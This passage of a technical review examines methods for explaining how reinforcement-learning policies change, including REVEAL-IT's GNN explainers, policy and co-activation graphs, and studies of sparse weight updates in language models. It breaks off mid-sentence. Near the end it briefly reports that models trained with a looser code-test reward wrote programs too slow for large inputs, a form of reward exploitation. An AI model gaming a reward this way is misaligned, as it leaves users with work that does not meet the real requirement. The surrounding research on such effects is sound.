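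A fair comparison of two networks would first have to match their units, for example by pairing those that respond most similarly to the same observations. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) treats both rescaling and relabelling as ambiguities to resolve before comparing two ReLU networks. Relabelling is less of a problem within a single run, where unit 5 at one checkpoint is the same unit as unit 5 at the previous checkpoint, with updated weights.

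### Testing a drawing by changing the weights

A drawing of a policy network is better evidence when someone also changes the weights highlighted in the drawing and observes how the agent behaves. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, using PPO policies that had finished training in small grid worlds, where an agent walks to a key or avoids moving obstacles.

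The researchers first made the networks easier to draw. During training, they penalised each weight according to its size and the distance between its two units in the drawing, which discouraged long connections unless they were useful enough to outweigh the penalty. The program also moved units within their layers to shorten the strongest connections, then deleted the weakest weights. With a strong enough penalty, the networks separated into visible modules, each linking the coordinates along one axis to the moves along that axis.

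Soligo and colleagues considered visual inspection subjective and hard to scale, so they tested what the modules did. They set all the weights in one module to −50, which in effect switches it off, and ran the agent for 10,000 episodes. In one key-finding policy, this made up and down moves 95 per cent less frequent. When they instead reversed the signs of the module's weights, the agent still moved up and down but did so wrongly, and the ratio of successes to failures for these moves fell from 37:1 to 1:103. In a policy trained with a weaker penalty, the modules were less distinct, and switching off the left–right module reduced left and right moves by only 42 per cent.

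At the penalty where modules first appeared, the readable networks' average return fell by 11 to 13 per cent in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8 per cent in the key task. The environments are also very simple, with grids no larger than four by four.

One drawing exposed a flaw in an agent that played Pong. The network kept strong connections from the opponent's position, apparently because this opponent always follows the ball. The agent could fail against an opponent that moved differently. Retraining the agent without the opponent's position in its observations reduced performance only slightly.

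Soligo and colleagues studied the weights of finished policies, but a similar test would suit a weight-change graph. One would take the later checkpoint, restore the earlier values of only the weights drawn as thick lines, and see whether the new behaviour disappears. In the toy driving policy, restoring the three thick lines around H2 lowers the probability of slowing down in close traffic from 67 per cent back to 39. This would show that those weight changes were necessary for the new behaviour, but not which experiences produced them.

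### Graphs of states and graphs of activity

Two other methods also describe a policy with a graph, but the nodes or the lines in them mean something else.

In an abstracted policy graph, each node is a group of states the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The network's units and weights do not appear. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build the graph from recorded transitions. Their algorithm sorts the states by the action the policy takes, then repeatedly splits groups by the yes-or-no feature that most affects the predicted return. It stops splitting when no feature makes much difference within any group. Finally, it estimates the arrows' probabilities by counting the recorded moves between groups.

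The algorithm was tested on a simulated production task, in which an agent makes a product from parts that may themselves require other parts. One node in an example graph contained every state in which the agent had parts 2 and 3, and its action was to make part 1, whose prerequisites were those two parts. A supervisor could check this against the rules of the task. On problems with 32,768 states, the algorithm correctly identified whether a feature mattered in a given state more than 93 per cent of the time when given a tenth of the states, and 98.7 per cent of the time when given 80 per cent. The graphs also stayed small, with the number of nodes growing more slowly than the number of parts as the number of states rose from 32 to about a billion.

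Topin and Veloso calculated these policies exactly, without neural networks, so the results don't show how well the method works with the errors of a partly trained network. The graph also describes only the current policy, since the algorithm discards any recorded transition where that policy would now act differently. To explain a change, one would have to build a graph at each checkpoint and compare them, which Topin and Veloso did not do. Rescaling or relabelling the units would not affect the comparison, because the graph depends on the policy's actions and expected returns, but the groups could differ between checkpoints and would need matching.

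A co-activation graph again uses the network's units as nodes. Each line shows how strongly the activity of two units is correlated over a chosen set of states, so a line can join units that have no direct connection. Rescaling a unit by a positive number does not change the lines, because correlation does not depend on the scale of a unit's output.

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, applied co-activation graph analysis to a trained DQN agent that drives a taxi with limited fuel. They used a model checker, a program that works through every state the policy can reach, to collect the states involved in completing one job and in completing two. They then ranked the units with PageRank, which gives a unit a high score if it correlates strongly with other high-scoring units. The 50 top-ranked units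 differed between the two sets of states, but the groups of closely correlated units were about 97 per cent the same. Gross and Spieker interpret this to mean that the same regions of the network handle both goals.

Gross and Spieker also tested the ranking by cutting the connections from the top-ranked inputs. For completing two jobs, these inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. Cutting their connections lowered the probability of completing two jobs from 1 to 0.25, as if the taxi were picking one of the four possible destinations at random. For completing one job, cutting the top-ranked inputs lowered the probability to zero. These tests provide stronger evidence than a drawing alone, but Gross and Spieker do not report cutting low-ranked inputs for comparison, which might have lowered the probability as well.

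The one-job graph also uses only 12 states. With 12 pairs of unrelated numbers, chance produces a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 about a third of the time. The two-job graph used 206 states, so its correlations are more reliable. Anyone comparing co-activation graphs from two checkpoints would need to use the same large set of states for both. Otherwise, the lines could change just because the taxi had started to visit different places.

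## How does REVEAL-IT decide which weight changes matter, and does it succeed?

REVEAL-IT chooses which of more than 12,000 weight changes to highlight by training a second network to predict, from those changes, how much the agent has just improved. It highlights the changes on which the prediction depends, rather than simply the largest ones, because large changes can have little effect. The predictions also determine what the agent practises next, so Ao and colleagues can offer both the drawings and the agent's scores as evidence for the method.

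### Learning progress as a guide to practice

Learning progress is the increase in return from one evaluation of the policy to the next. Suppose that after a stretch of practice, a household agent's success rate rises from 95 to 96 per cent at opening the microwave and from 30 to 50 per cent at finding an apple, but stays at zero at heating an apple because the agent rarely finds one. A program that follows learning progress would choose finding apples next, then move on to heating once finding levels off and heating starts to improve, so nobody has to set the order in advance. Always choosing the weakest skill would waste the next stretch on heating.

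Choosing training tasks to suit the agent's current ability is called curriculum learning, and Ao and colleagues note that it is common in reinforcement learning.

Learning progress is a noisy guide because it is the difference between two estimates. If the true success rate is around 50 per cent and each evaluation uses 20 episodes, each estimate is typically off by about 11 percentage points. The difference is typically off by about 16 points, which can easily hide a real gain of 10.

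### The training loop

REVEAL-IT repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a sequence of sub-tasks, at random in the first round.
2. The agent practises them, and an ordinary algorithm such as PPO updates its policy.
3. At regular intervals the program evaluates the policy, recording the return and which of the policy network's units are active.
4. It stores the absolute change in each weight as a graph, together with the learning progress.
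5. A graph neural network (GNN), which takes a graph as input, trains on the stored graphs to predict learning progress.
6. A GNN explainer trains to split each graph into an important part and an unimportant remainder.
7. The program draws the next sub-tasks according to their predicted progress.

Early predictions are based on very little data, so the program chooses mostly at random at first and relies more on the predictions over time. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily guarantee that the agent and the GNN will train stably together.

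The REVEAL-IT paper often uses the name "GNN explainer" for both the network that predicts progress and the one that selects weight changes. The difference matters when reading the results because the algorithm uses the predictor to score the sub-tasks.

The predictor's role is also not obvious, because a weight-change graph for "open microwave 1" exists only after the agent has practised that sub-task, and by then the program has measured the progress directly. The GNN might still help by smoothing noisy measurements, or by recognising productive updates across different sub-tasks. Either way, the program relies on the assumption that a sub-task whose recent updates looked productive will be productive again.

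### From a graph to a prediction

A GNN works by message passing. Each node sends a message to its neighbours, combines the messages it receives, and uses the result to update its representation, a list of numbers. After two rounds, a node's representation also reflects its neighbours' neighbours.

The toy driving policy with hidden units H1 and H2 shows how this works. Suppose every unit starts with the number 1, and each message is the sender's number multiplied by the absolute change on the connection. Each unit adds the messages it receives to its own number. After one round, H2 has 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 3.4, while H1, whose connections barely changed, has 1.1. The input for the gap has 1.7 after the first round and 3.85 after the second, mostly because it connects to H2, whose number already reflects the large changes on its connections to the outputs.

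A final function turns all the units' numbers into one prediction. In a real GNN, the rules for sending and combining messages have their own weights, which training adjusts to reduce the squared difference between predicted and measured progress.

The graphs record the size of each weight change but not its sign, so the predictor must make the same prediction for an update that raises the return by 10 and for the reverse update, which lowers it by 10. It can learn that changes in certain parts of the network tend to accompany improvement, but not which direction of change improves the return.

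### From a prediction to an explanation

The explainer's objective comes from *GNNExplainer* (2019), which measures the importance of part of a graph by its mutual information with the GNN's prediction:

$$\max_{G_X}\; MI(Y, G_X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_X)$$

Here $Y$ is the prediction, $G_X$ is the selected part of the graph, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The GNN's weights stay fixed at this stage, so the first term is constant. Maximising mutual information therefore means finding the part of the graph that, on its own, leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction.

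REVEAL-IT uses the loss of PGExplainer, a later method by Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. One of their tests concerned molecules, which a GNN classified by whether they cause mutations. Atoms are the nodes, and the explainer has to find the chemical group responsible for the prediction. Its loss has two main parts:

$$-\sum_{c} P(c \mid G_O)\,\log P(c \mid G_X) \;+\; \text{size penalty}$$

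The sum runs over the possible classes $c$, and $G_O$ is the full graph. Suppose the GNN gives a molecule a 90 per cent probability of causing mutations. If one part of the molecule alone gives 85 per cent, the sum is 0.34, close to its minimum of 0.33. If another part gives 50 per cent, the sum is 0.69, so the explainer selects the first part. Selecting the whole molecule would always give the minimum, so the loss also penalises selecting many connections.

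The 12,288 connections between the layers of the household agent's network have about $10^{3699}$ subsets, far too many to try. PGExplainer instead uses a small neural network to compute each connection's probability of selection from the GNN's representations of the two nodes it joins. During training, each connection receives a random weight between 0 and 1 that reflects this probability, rather than being fully included or excluded, so PGExplainer can improve the selection with gradients.

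The same small network handles every connection in every graph, so it can explain a new graph without further training. Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, which fits a separate selection to each graph. This is useful in REVEAL-IT because the agent's training keeps producing new weight-change graphs.

To get the final drawing, Ao and colleagues discard connections with low importance and keep a single connected piece. They justify this by saying that the true explanations in all their datasets are connected. That holds for the patterns graph researchers plant in artificial test graphs, but there is no obvious reason why the important weight changes in a policy should all be connected.

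PGExplainer's loss is also designed for a GNN that chooses between classes, whereas REVEAL-IT's predictor outputs a number. In describing the loss, Ao and colleagues do not explain how they handle this difference. One could replace the sum in the loss with the squared difference between the predictions from the full graph and from the selected part. Other researchers have developed explainers, such as RegExplainer, specifically for GNNs that predict numbers (*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, 2025).

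According to *MEGAN* (2022), explainers applied to an already trained GNN can show which parts of a graph matter to a predicted number, but not how they contribute to it. A weight change highlighted with a thick line might therefore have lowered the predicted progress, and a reader could mistake it for a place where the agent learned something useful.

### Household chores

ALFWorld has six kinds of chores, such as cleaning an object and putting it away, or finding two objects and putting them both away. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. REVEAL-IT and its two variants differ only in the explainer.

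Most of the figures for other agents match those already published in *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). InstructBLIP was the best of the four vision-language models (which take images and text as input) in Ao and colleagues' comparison. Ao and colleagues left out EMMA, Yang and colleagues' own agent.

| Chore | REVEAL-IT | REVEAL-IT with GNNExplainer | REVEAL-IT with MixupExplainer | PPO | InstructBLIP | EMMA |
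|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Pick | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Heat | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Cool | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Look | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Pick two | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

An overall success rate of 0.80 is impressive for an agent that acts from images, and not far below the human rate of 0.91. But it was not the best published result for such an agent. EMMA learned by imitating a language model that received a text description of the same scene. Ao and colleagues stress that REVEAL-IT needs no such help, and say that the other agents used language models to generate planning steps during training. This is true of EMMA, but InstructBLIP and the other vision-language models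 in the comparison learned from a fixed set of demonstrations, as Yang and colleagues explain.

The comparison with InstructBLIP provides little evidence about the explanations, because the two agents differ in almost every respect. PPO is a more relevant baseline, but Ao and colleagues argue that training directly on complete chores is inefficient and that sub-tasks work better. If their PPO agent trained on complete chores, much of the difference between 0.04 and 0.80 could come simply from using sub-tasks. The tables don't include an agent that practised the same sub-tasks in random order, or in an order based on measured progress without a GNN.

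The variants come closest to testing the explainer. REVEAL-IT's own explainer did best on all six kinds of chore, and the differences are large. If Ao and colleagues used the same 134 test chores as Yang and colleagues, the 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points from the choice of chores, less than half the gap between it and 0.64. This margin does not include differences between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

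The variants also used the settings from their developers' released code because, Ao and colleagues explain, time was limited. Those settings suited other kinds of graph, so a poor score might reflect poor tuning. It is also unclear why replacing the explainer changed the agent's performance so much, since the algorithm chooses sub-tasks by the predictor's scores. Either the explainer affects the choice in a way that the algorithm's listing omits, or replacing it also changed the predictor.

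With the least effective explainer that Ao and colleagues tested, REVEAL-IT still reached 0.52, and its lead over PPO fell from 76 percentage points to 48. Most of the improvement therefore does not depend on having the best explainer, but the experiments don't show how much of it needs an explainer at all.

### What the agent practised

Ao and colleagues also tracked how often each kind of sub-task came up. At the start, when sub-tasks were chosen at random, "put" was the most common. "Look", "pick" and "find" then became much more frequent, and later declined as sub-tasks such as "clean", "heat" and "examine" became more common. This order makes sense because an agent has to find an apple before it can heat one. Ao and colleagues conclude that the explainer has understood the agent's learning process.

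Any reasonable measure of learning progress would produce a similar order, because an agent improves first at skills that don't depend on other skills. The shift is good evidence that the program responded to the agent's progress. It is much weaker evidence about the highlighted weights, because a program that compared only success rates could have made the same choices.

### Six control tasks

Ao and colleagues also tried REVEAL-IT on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk and balancing a pole on a cart. They combined it with PPO and two related algorithms, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and basic policy gradient (PG). Without REVEAL-IT, the agents trained for a million time steps. With it, the PPO and PG agents trained for 900,000 and the A2C agent for 800,000. The table shows how much better or worse the final score was with REVEAL-IT.

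| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Inverted pendulum | Reacher | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +4% | −6% | +2% | −9% | +3% | +7% |
| A2C | +13% | +18% | −4% | −6% | −30% | +20% |
| PG | +23% | −9% | −5% | +16% | +12% | +21% |

Eleven of the 18 scores improved and seven fell. Ao and colleagues conclude that REVEAL-IT makes learning easier in several environments. The HalfCheetah and Walker scores support this, since they improved under all three algorithms. But if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about 24 per cent of the time. The results have no error bars, so readers can't tell which changes exceed the ordinary variation between runs.

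REVEAL-IT's shorter training is an advantage when the scores are equal, but the size of that advantage depends on what the plain algorithms had scored by the same point. If PPO's score on a task had stopped rising by 900,000 steps, ending its training there would not have lowered its score. A fair comparison would give both agents' scores after the same number of steps, over several runs.

Unlike ALFWorld's tasks, these also don't divide naturally into sub-tasks. A walking figure has to do one thing continuously, so it is harder to see what a better order of practice would be.

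### A correct explanation of the wrong thing

PGExplainer explains a GNN's predictions. In REVEAL-IT, the GNN predicts how much the agent improved, so even a perfect explainer would only identify the weight changes the GNN used for its prediction, which may not be the changes that made the agent better.

If the agent makes large updates and improves quickly early in training, and both the updates and the improvements shrink later, a GNN could predict progress quite well by adding up the sizes of all the weight changes. The explainer would correctly highlight the largest changes, since they contribute most to the total. But some of those changes might be useless to the agent, and a small change elsewhere might have taught it to open the microwave. Neither the GNN's training nor the explainer's would penalise this mistake.

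The same thing can happen with particular parts of the network. If some unrelated units happen to drift while the agent learns to find apples, their drift predicts progress just as well as the useful changes do. Telling the two apart requires either many training runs in which they don't always occur together, or an experiment that changes one without the other.

In an appendix, Ao and colleagues reply to the suggestion that they merely applied an existing explainer. They say their purpose is radically different from finding important edges, because they match the highlighted updates with the agent's abilities. They also use this match to check whether the predictor has learned how learning leads to ability, and so whether its scores for the sub-tasks can be trusted. This answers the objection only if they have an independent way to tell which parts of the policy support which abilities.

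REVEAL-IT measures the agent's ability by which units are active during evaluation. It tags these units as the "ground truth" for the explanation, then reports how much the units the explainer highlights overlap with those active in successful tasks. It takes a match to mean that the explainer has found the parts of the policy that matter for the agent's essential abilities.

A unit can be active, for example because it responds to the brightness of the kitchen, and still have almost no effect on which action the agent chooses. Overlap with the active units would also occur even if the explainer could not identify which weight changes matter, because training mostly changes the weights of active units. And if the explainer is trained to pick out active units, a high overlap mainly shows that it learned to do so.

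The overlap also needs a comparison with chance. If 60 per cent of the units are active during an evaluation, then about 60 per cent of units picked at random will be active too. An explainer would have to do clearly better than that, and better than simply picking the units with the largest changes.

In one useful comparison, Ao and colleagues tested an explainer trained in advance on data from other sequences of sub-tasks in the same environment. It performed worse than the one trained alongside the agent. They suggest that different sub-tasks place different demands on the agent and that the earlier training biased the explainer. The result shows that the explainer learns something specific to the current run, which could be where the agent's abilities lie or just which units this network tends to activate.

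They also respond to the concern that the target keeps moving, because the active units change as the policy improves. They argue that this is not a problem, because the predictor can use those changes to estimate how far the agent has progressed. That is a fair point about predicting progress, but it does not help someone compare two drawings, because the explainer's own weights also changed between them. A line could become thick because the policy changed in a new place or because the explainer now selects differently. Beechey and Şimşek's explanation networks had a similar problem.

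Ao and colleagues see it as a strength that REVEAL-IT needs no structural causal model, a diagram with equations that specifies what causes what in the environment. Such models are hard to write for an environment as complicated as a household. But the claim that the highlighted updates caused the agent's success would need a causal model or an experiment to justify it, and REVEAL-IT provides neither.

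### Do GNN explainers find what the GNN relies on?

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what a model relied on. Researchers have tested the faithfulness of PGExplainer and similar tools on molecules and other ordinary graphs. This is easier than testing them on a policy's weight changes, for which nobody has a comparable set of correct answers. Luo and colleagues built artificial graphs in which a planted pattern, such as a small house shape, determined the correct label. PGExplainer recovered these patterns better than earlier methods, by up to 24.7 per cent on the standard accuracy measure. In a set of 4,337 real molecules, it picked out a chemical group already known to cause mutations.

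Later results are less encouraging. The explainer evaluates part of a graph by feeding that part alone to the GNN, which was trained only on whole graphs. *MixupExplainer* (2023) shows that the GNN's internal representations of such fragments are often far from those of whole graphs. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) compares statistics such as the number of connections per node, and finds that PGExplainer's selections are often unlike the original graphs. The GNN's predictions for such unfamiliar inputs may be unreliable, and the explainer uses those predictions to optimise its selection.

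The problem could be severe for weight changes. A real policy update typically alters thousands of weights, so a graph in which only the connections among eight units changed is unlike anything in the GNN's training data. MixupExplainer is designed to reduce this problem, yet it gave the worst results in REVEAL-IT. Either the mismatch matters less here than expected, or the default settings prevented the method from working properly.

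A small part of a graph can also be enough for a prediction without being necessary for it. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the mutual-information objective captures only sufficiency. Ao and colleagues go further and claim that removing features from the best selection would change the prediction. If two groups of weights change together in every update, either group may be enough to predict progress. The explainer can then highlight one group and omit the other, which the size penalty favors.

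*GNNX-BENCH* (2023) reports evidence of this kind of redundancy. Its developers ran seven explainers on six datasets and removed the connections ranked most important. A new GNN trained on what remained still had high accuracy. *Robust Ante-hoc Graph Explainer using Bilevel Optimization* (2023) describes the opposite test, in which a GNN was trained on the explanations alone, using molecules labelled for whether they cause mutations. PGExplainer's and GNNExplainer's selections did poorly compared with those of the paper's own method.

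Neither test measures faithfulness directly, because a newly trained GNN can use information that the original GNN did not use. But the tests show that relevant information may also lie outside a highlighted part, and that the part may not be a good summary of that information.

Explanations can also vary from run to run. *LogicXGNN* (2025) found that the quality of PGExplainer's explanations depended heavily on its settings and the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. PGExplainer may still be one of the steadier tools, since *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) cites an earlier comparison in which its explanations were about 35 per cent less unstable than the average for other explainers. A simple check for REVEAL-IT would be to train several explainers on the same stored graphs with different seeds. If they highlighted different weights, a reader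 would have no reason to prefer one drawing to another.

### Undoing the highlighted changes

Ao and colleagues report no experiment that undoes the highlighted updates to see whether the return falls. They also do not test whether the drawings help people understand the agent better, although they say the highlighting is meant to make the learning process comprehensible to humans.

For the first experiment, one would restore the highlighted weights to their earlier values and measure the return on the relevant sub-task, and also do the reverse, adding only the highlighted changes to the earlier policy. In the toy driving policy, adding only the three largest changes to the earlier weights raises the probability of slowing down in close traffic to 64 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the full update. Those three changes are therefore nearly sufficient for the new behaviour in that state.

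Restoring the highlighted weights to their old values could lower the return even if REVEAL-IT had chosen the wrong weights, because the remaining weights have adapted to the new values. The comparison should therefore include equally many weights chosen at random from those that changed by similar amounts, and the weights with the largest changes overall. If restoring the highlighted weights hurt "open microwave 1" much more than restoring either of the other sets, and left unrelated sub-tasks mostly intact, that would be strong evidence that REVEAL-IT had found the changes behind that skill. If restoring the weights with the largest changes had the same effect, the GNN and its explainer would have added nothing to ranking weights by how much they changed.

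## Which weights change when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

Researchers have run experiments similar to those missing from the work on REVEAL-IT, but on language models. These models have billions of weights, too many for a weight-change graph, so researchers count the weights that change, locate them in the network, and transfer selected changes from one model to another.

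### A language model as a policy

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time. The network gives every token a probability of coming next, and one complete answer is an episode. To train from human preferences, developers ask people which of two answers is better. They then either train a separate reward model to predict those choices and use it with an algorithm such as PPO, or apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a reward model. When answers can be checked, a program computes the reward, for instance by comparing the result of a maths problem with the known solution. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this, samples several answers to the same question and estimates each answer's advantage as its reward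 minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the estimates are +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for the rest.

### Counting the weights that stay the same

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by at most 0.00001. By this measure, reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

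The changes were spread across the layers, with similar shares of weights changing in nearly all the weight matrices, but the normalisation layers hardly changed. A matrix's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build it, and the updates had 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum possible rank. An update can have full rank but change few weights. For example, changing only the diagonal of a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns alters 0.1 per cent of its weights but takes 1,000 independent patterns. Weak patterns count towards rank as much as strong ones, so a few strong patterns may still produce most of a full-rank update's effect.

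Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed about 37 per cent of the weights. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5 per cent also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7 per cent expected if the locations were unrelated. Some overlap remained when the seed, data and algorithm all differed.

Mukherjee and colleagues then noted which weights had changed by the end of a full training run, went back to the starting model, and repeated the run with all the other weights frozen. With DPO, the partly frozen model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 for full training. With PRIME, an algorithm that trains on checkable answers, its accuracy on 500 maths problems was 72.2 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent for full training.

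So the frozen weights did not need to change. But the experiment did not compare the chosen weights with an equally large set picked at random, so we don't know whether the chosen ones were special. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that 100 per cent of the weights in the two versions matched to within 0.0001. That is a loose standard for runs with a learning rate of 0.0000005. A weight would typically need about 200 steps in one direction to move that far, and many may never have done so in either run.

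Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a main cause of the small number of weight changes is training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. Reinforcement learning itself may not be the reason. When a model learned by imitation from its own correct answers, 91 per cent of its weights stayed the same, compared with under 8 per cent when DPO used answers unlike the model's own.

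### An update that disappears in storage

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Around 0.02, the available values are 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014. Suppose a weight starts at 0.02002 and a training step adds 0.000003, a typical amount in this kind of training. The result, 0.020023, rounds back to 0.02002, so the stored weight does not change.

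The training program normally preserves the update in a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, where small steps add up. After 20 steps in the same direction, the precise copy has moved by 0.00006, but the stored weight is still 0.02002. At the 21st step, the precise copy passes the midpoint between two storable values, and the stored weight jumps to 0.02014. Someone comparing stored checkpoints from before that step would conclude that training had not affected this weight.

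For a weight of 0.0002, the values that can be stored are only about 0.000001 apart, so a single step of 0.000003 changes the stored value. But the tolerance of 0.00001 would count this weight as unchanged too. The choice of tolerance greatly affects some published figures. In one model trained from preferences, Mukherjee and colleagues found 96 per cent of weights unchanged at their usual tolerance, but only 72 per cent at a tolerance a thousand times smaller.

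In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured the rounding effect directly in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each training step, about 99 per cent of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99 per cent of the stored values did not change. An update is certain to change the stored value only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. They predicted from the sizes of the weights alone that rounding would hide 95 to 98 per cent of single-step updates.

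These figures are for single steps, and more changes are visible over a whole run. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a test of whether each weight's stored bits were identical before and after training. By this test, between 36 and 92 per cent of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 19 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36 and 38 per cent, came from two versions of a small model that had unusually long training.

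When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that it mostly disappeared when the weights were stored in 32 bits. Reinforcement learning therefore changes most weights very slightly rather than leaving them untouched, and the storage format hides many of the changes. The difference from supervised fine-tuning is real, but part of it may come from the smaller learning rates that, as Miahi and Belilovsky note, reinforcement learning typically uses.

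### Where the visible changes fall

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They argue that because the precise copy accumulates small steps, a weight can stay the same in storage throughout a long run only if training never moves it far. In five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, they found that the changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns of the weight matrices. Within a single run, the stripes appeared early and persisted.

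The changes fell on principal weights less often than chance would predict, and on very small weights more often. The researchers define principal weights as the largest entries in an approximation of a weight matrix that keeps only its few strongest patterns.

Rounding complicates this result because it hides changes to large weights more than changes to small ones. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by excluding principal weights that were also small, and the remaining principal weights overlapped even less with the weights that changed. But this left the large principal weights, where rounding hides the most changes. Comparing the 32-bit copies of the weights would be a better test.

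Zhu and colleagues also rewrote two layers of a model so that its weights were different but its outputs were identical. After training, the locations of the changes in those layers matched those in an ordinary run no better than chance, while the match in the untouched layers stayed high. They take this as strong causal evidence that the structure of the starting weights influences where the updates occur. Part of the effect in one layer is trivial, because the rewriting also reordered some of its components. Rewriting also changes which weights are small. But the two versions behaved identically before training, so the location of a change can depend on how a network encodes its behaviour, and a stripe in a weight matrix is therefore not evidence of a particular skill.

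Zhu and colleagues also trained a model while allowing only certain weights to change. They chose these weights before training, unlike Mukherjee and colleagues. The table gives the average score on four maths tests.

| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Not principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
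| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst results, as the researchers had predicted. But the differences are small and have no error margins, and training a random 74 per cent of the weights came within about two points of training all of them. Apparently, training many different sets of weights can produce much the same improvement.

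The amount the weights change is also a poor predictor of how the model will perform. *PRISM* (2026) tracked reinforcement learning from two starting models, one of which had received extra training beforehand. The size and sparsity of the weight changes followed nearly identical curves, yet the final models performed differently. In both cases, most of the change came in the first 200 to 400 of 960 steps.

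### Transplanting part of an update

A transplant adds selected weight changes to the original model to see whether the new behaviour appears. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, selected the changes by pattern rather than by location. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits the update to a weight matrix into simple patterns:

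$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern responds to one direction in the layer's input, $v_i$, and writes one direction to its output, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Cai and colleagues kept only the strongest pattern in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the original model. The resulting models averaged 99 per cent of the fully trained models' accuracy. Other single patterns gave lower accuracy, and the same procedure did not work for supervised fine-tuning.

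The 99 per cent figure is a ratio of accuracies, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of "performance gains" recovered. If training raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, a transplant that reaches 79.2 per cent has 99 per cent of the final accuracy but 92 per cent of the gain. The original model, with no transplant, would score 87.5 per cent on this measure. Even so, the result is good evidence that the strongest patterns can produce most of the improvement in reasoning.

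The scaling also matters, because the experiment shows what an amplified part of the update can do, which may differ from what that part did in the trained model. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that the weaker patterns together make up almost all of an update's size, and that the strongest one has too little effect without scaling. If the strongest pattern accounts for 4 per cent of the squared size, the transplant multiplies it by five. However, in a chess-playing language model examined in *The Weight of Silence* (2026), one pattern accounted for 89 per cent of the squared change in the matrix that changed most, so it would need almost no amplification.

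Ye and colleagues also found that such transplants can weaken some abilities. For one model with 7 billion weights, keeping only the strongest patterns lowered the score for following instructions from 78.2 to 74.6 and the safety score from 77.4 to 73.2. Most of the other models they tested also scored lower on instructions, general knowledge and safety. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker patterns preserve these abilities, but amplifying the strongest pattern could also have caused the damage. The 7-billion-weight transplant scored below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently its starting model, on instructions and safety, even though that model contains none of the update. Transplanting the strongest pattern at its original size would help separate the two explanations.

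Two separate runs may change many of the same weights but move them in unrelated ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning and found that their updates to the same layer were nearly orthogonal, so knowing the direction of one update is almost no help in predicting the direction of the other.

### Strengthening and reversing a behaviour

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weight difference controls one behaviour. They trained models to solve programming problems with rewards of varying strictness. The strict reward required a program to pass every test, while looser ones left out tests with large inputs. Models trained with a loose reward wrote more programs that were too slow for those inputs.

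The researchers took two models that shared a starting point and differed in how strict the reward was, and combined their weights:

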